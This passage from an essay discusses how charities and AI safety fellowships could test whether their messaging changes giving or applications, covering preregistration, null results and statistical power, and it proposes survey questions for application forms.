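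Researchers can guard against this by registering their outcomes in advance and agreeing with the charity that they will publish whatever they find. The relief charity's researchers listed their outcomes in *Preregistration for the first run*, including whether people gave and how much. They later admitted that they hadn't planned for the same people receiving emails in both years. Powdthavee and colleagues also registered their climate experiment in advance, and reported that the letters had no detectable effect on donations.

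A clear finding of no effect can be very useful. The economist Anya Samek studied more than half a million new donors to American public television stations and a national non-profit, some of whom got a thank-you call. Fundraising professionals expected the calls to increase the share who gave again by about 80%, but the calls made no difference. Professionals who are confident that urgency works could be just as wrong.

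These studies also need funding. *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025) sought $52,747 to test messages about different AI harms on about 1,600 people. In early December 2025, with 15 days left, the proposal had raised nothing. Its eight conditions would have had about 200 people each if everyone took part in one experiment. If 3% of people normally signed a petition, a comparison between two groups of that size could reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 10%. Testing messages in emails to a charity's existing list would cost less per person, because the charity already has the addresses and sends appeals anyway.

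### Questions for application and donation forms

Fellowships and charities could add a few questions now, without waiting for an experiment:

- When did you first seriously consider working on AI safety, or giving to it? (Month and year.)
- What made you apply or give now? (An open box, placed before any question that mentions timelines.)
- By what year do you think AI is as likely as not to do most intellectual work about as well as people? (With "I don't have a view" as an option.)
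- Which of these have you read, watched or used in the past three months? (A list of messages and new AI models, plus one invented title to show how often people tick things they haven't seen.)
- If you hadn't applied or given here, what would you have done? (For donors, the options should separate giving to AI safety later from giving to another cause or keeping the money.)
- May we contact you again in two years, whether or not we accept you?

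The answers would still be self-reported, and applicants may guess what a recruiter wants to hear. The form should therefore ask these questions after people submit their application, and promise not to show the answers to anyone who selects applicants. The wording should stay the same in every round so that rewording can't cause a change in the answers.

Organisations could also publish weekly counts of the forms people start and finish, always measured at the same stages.
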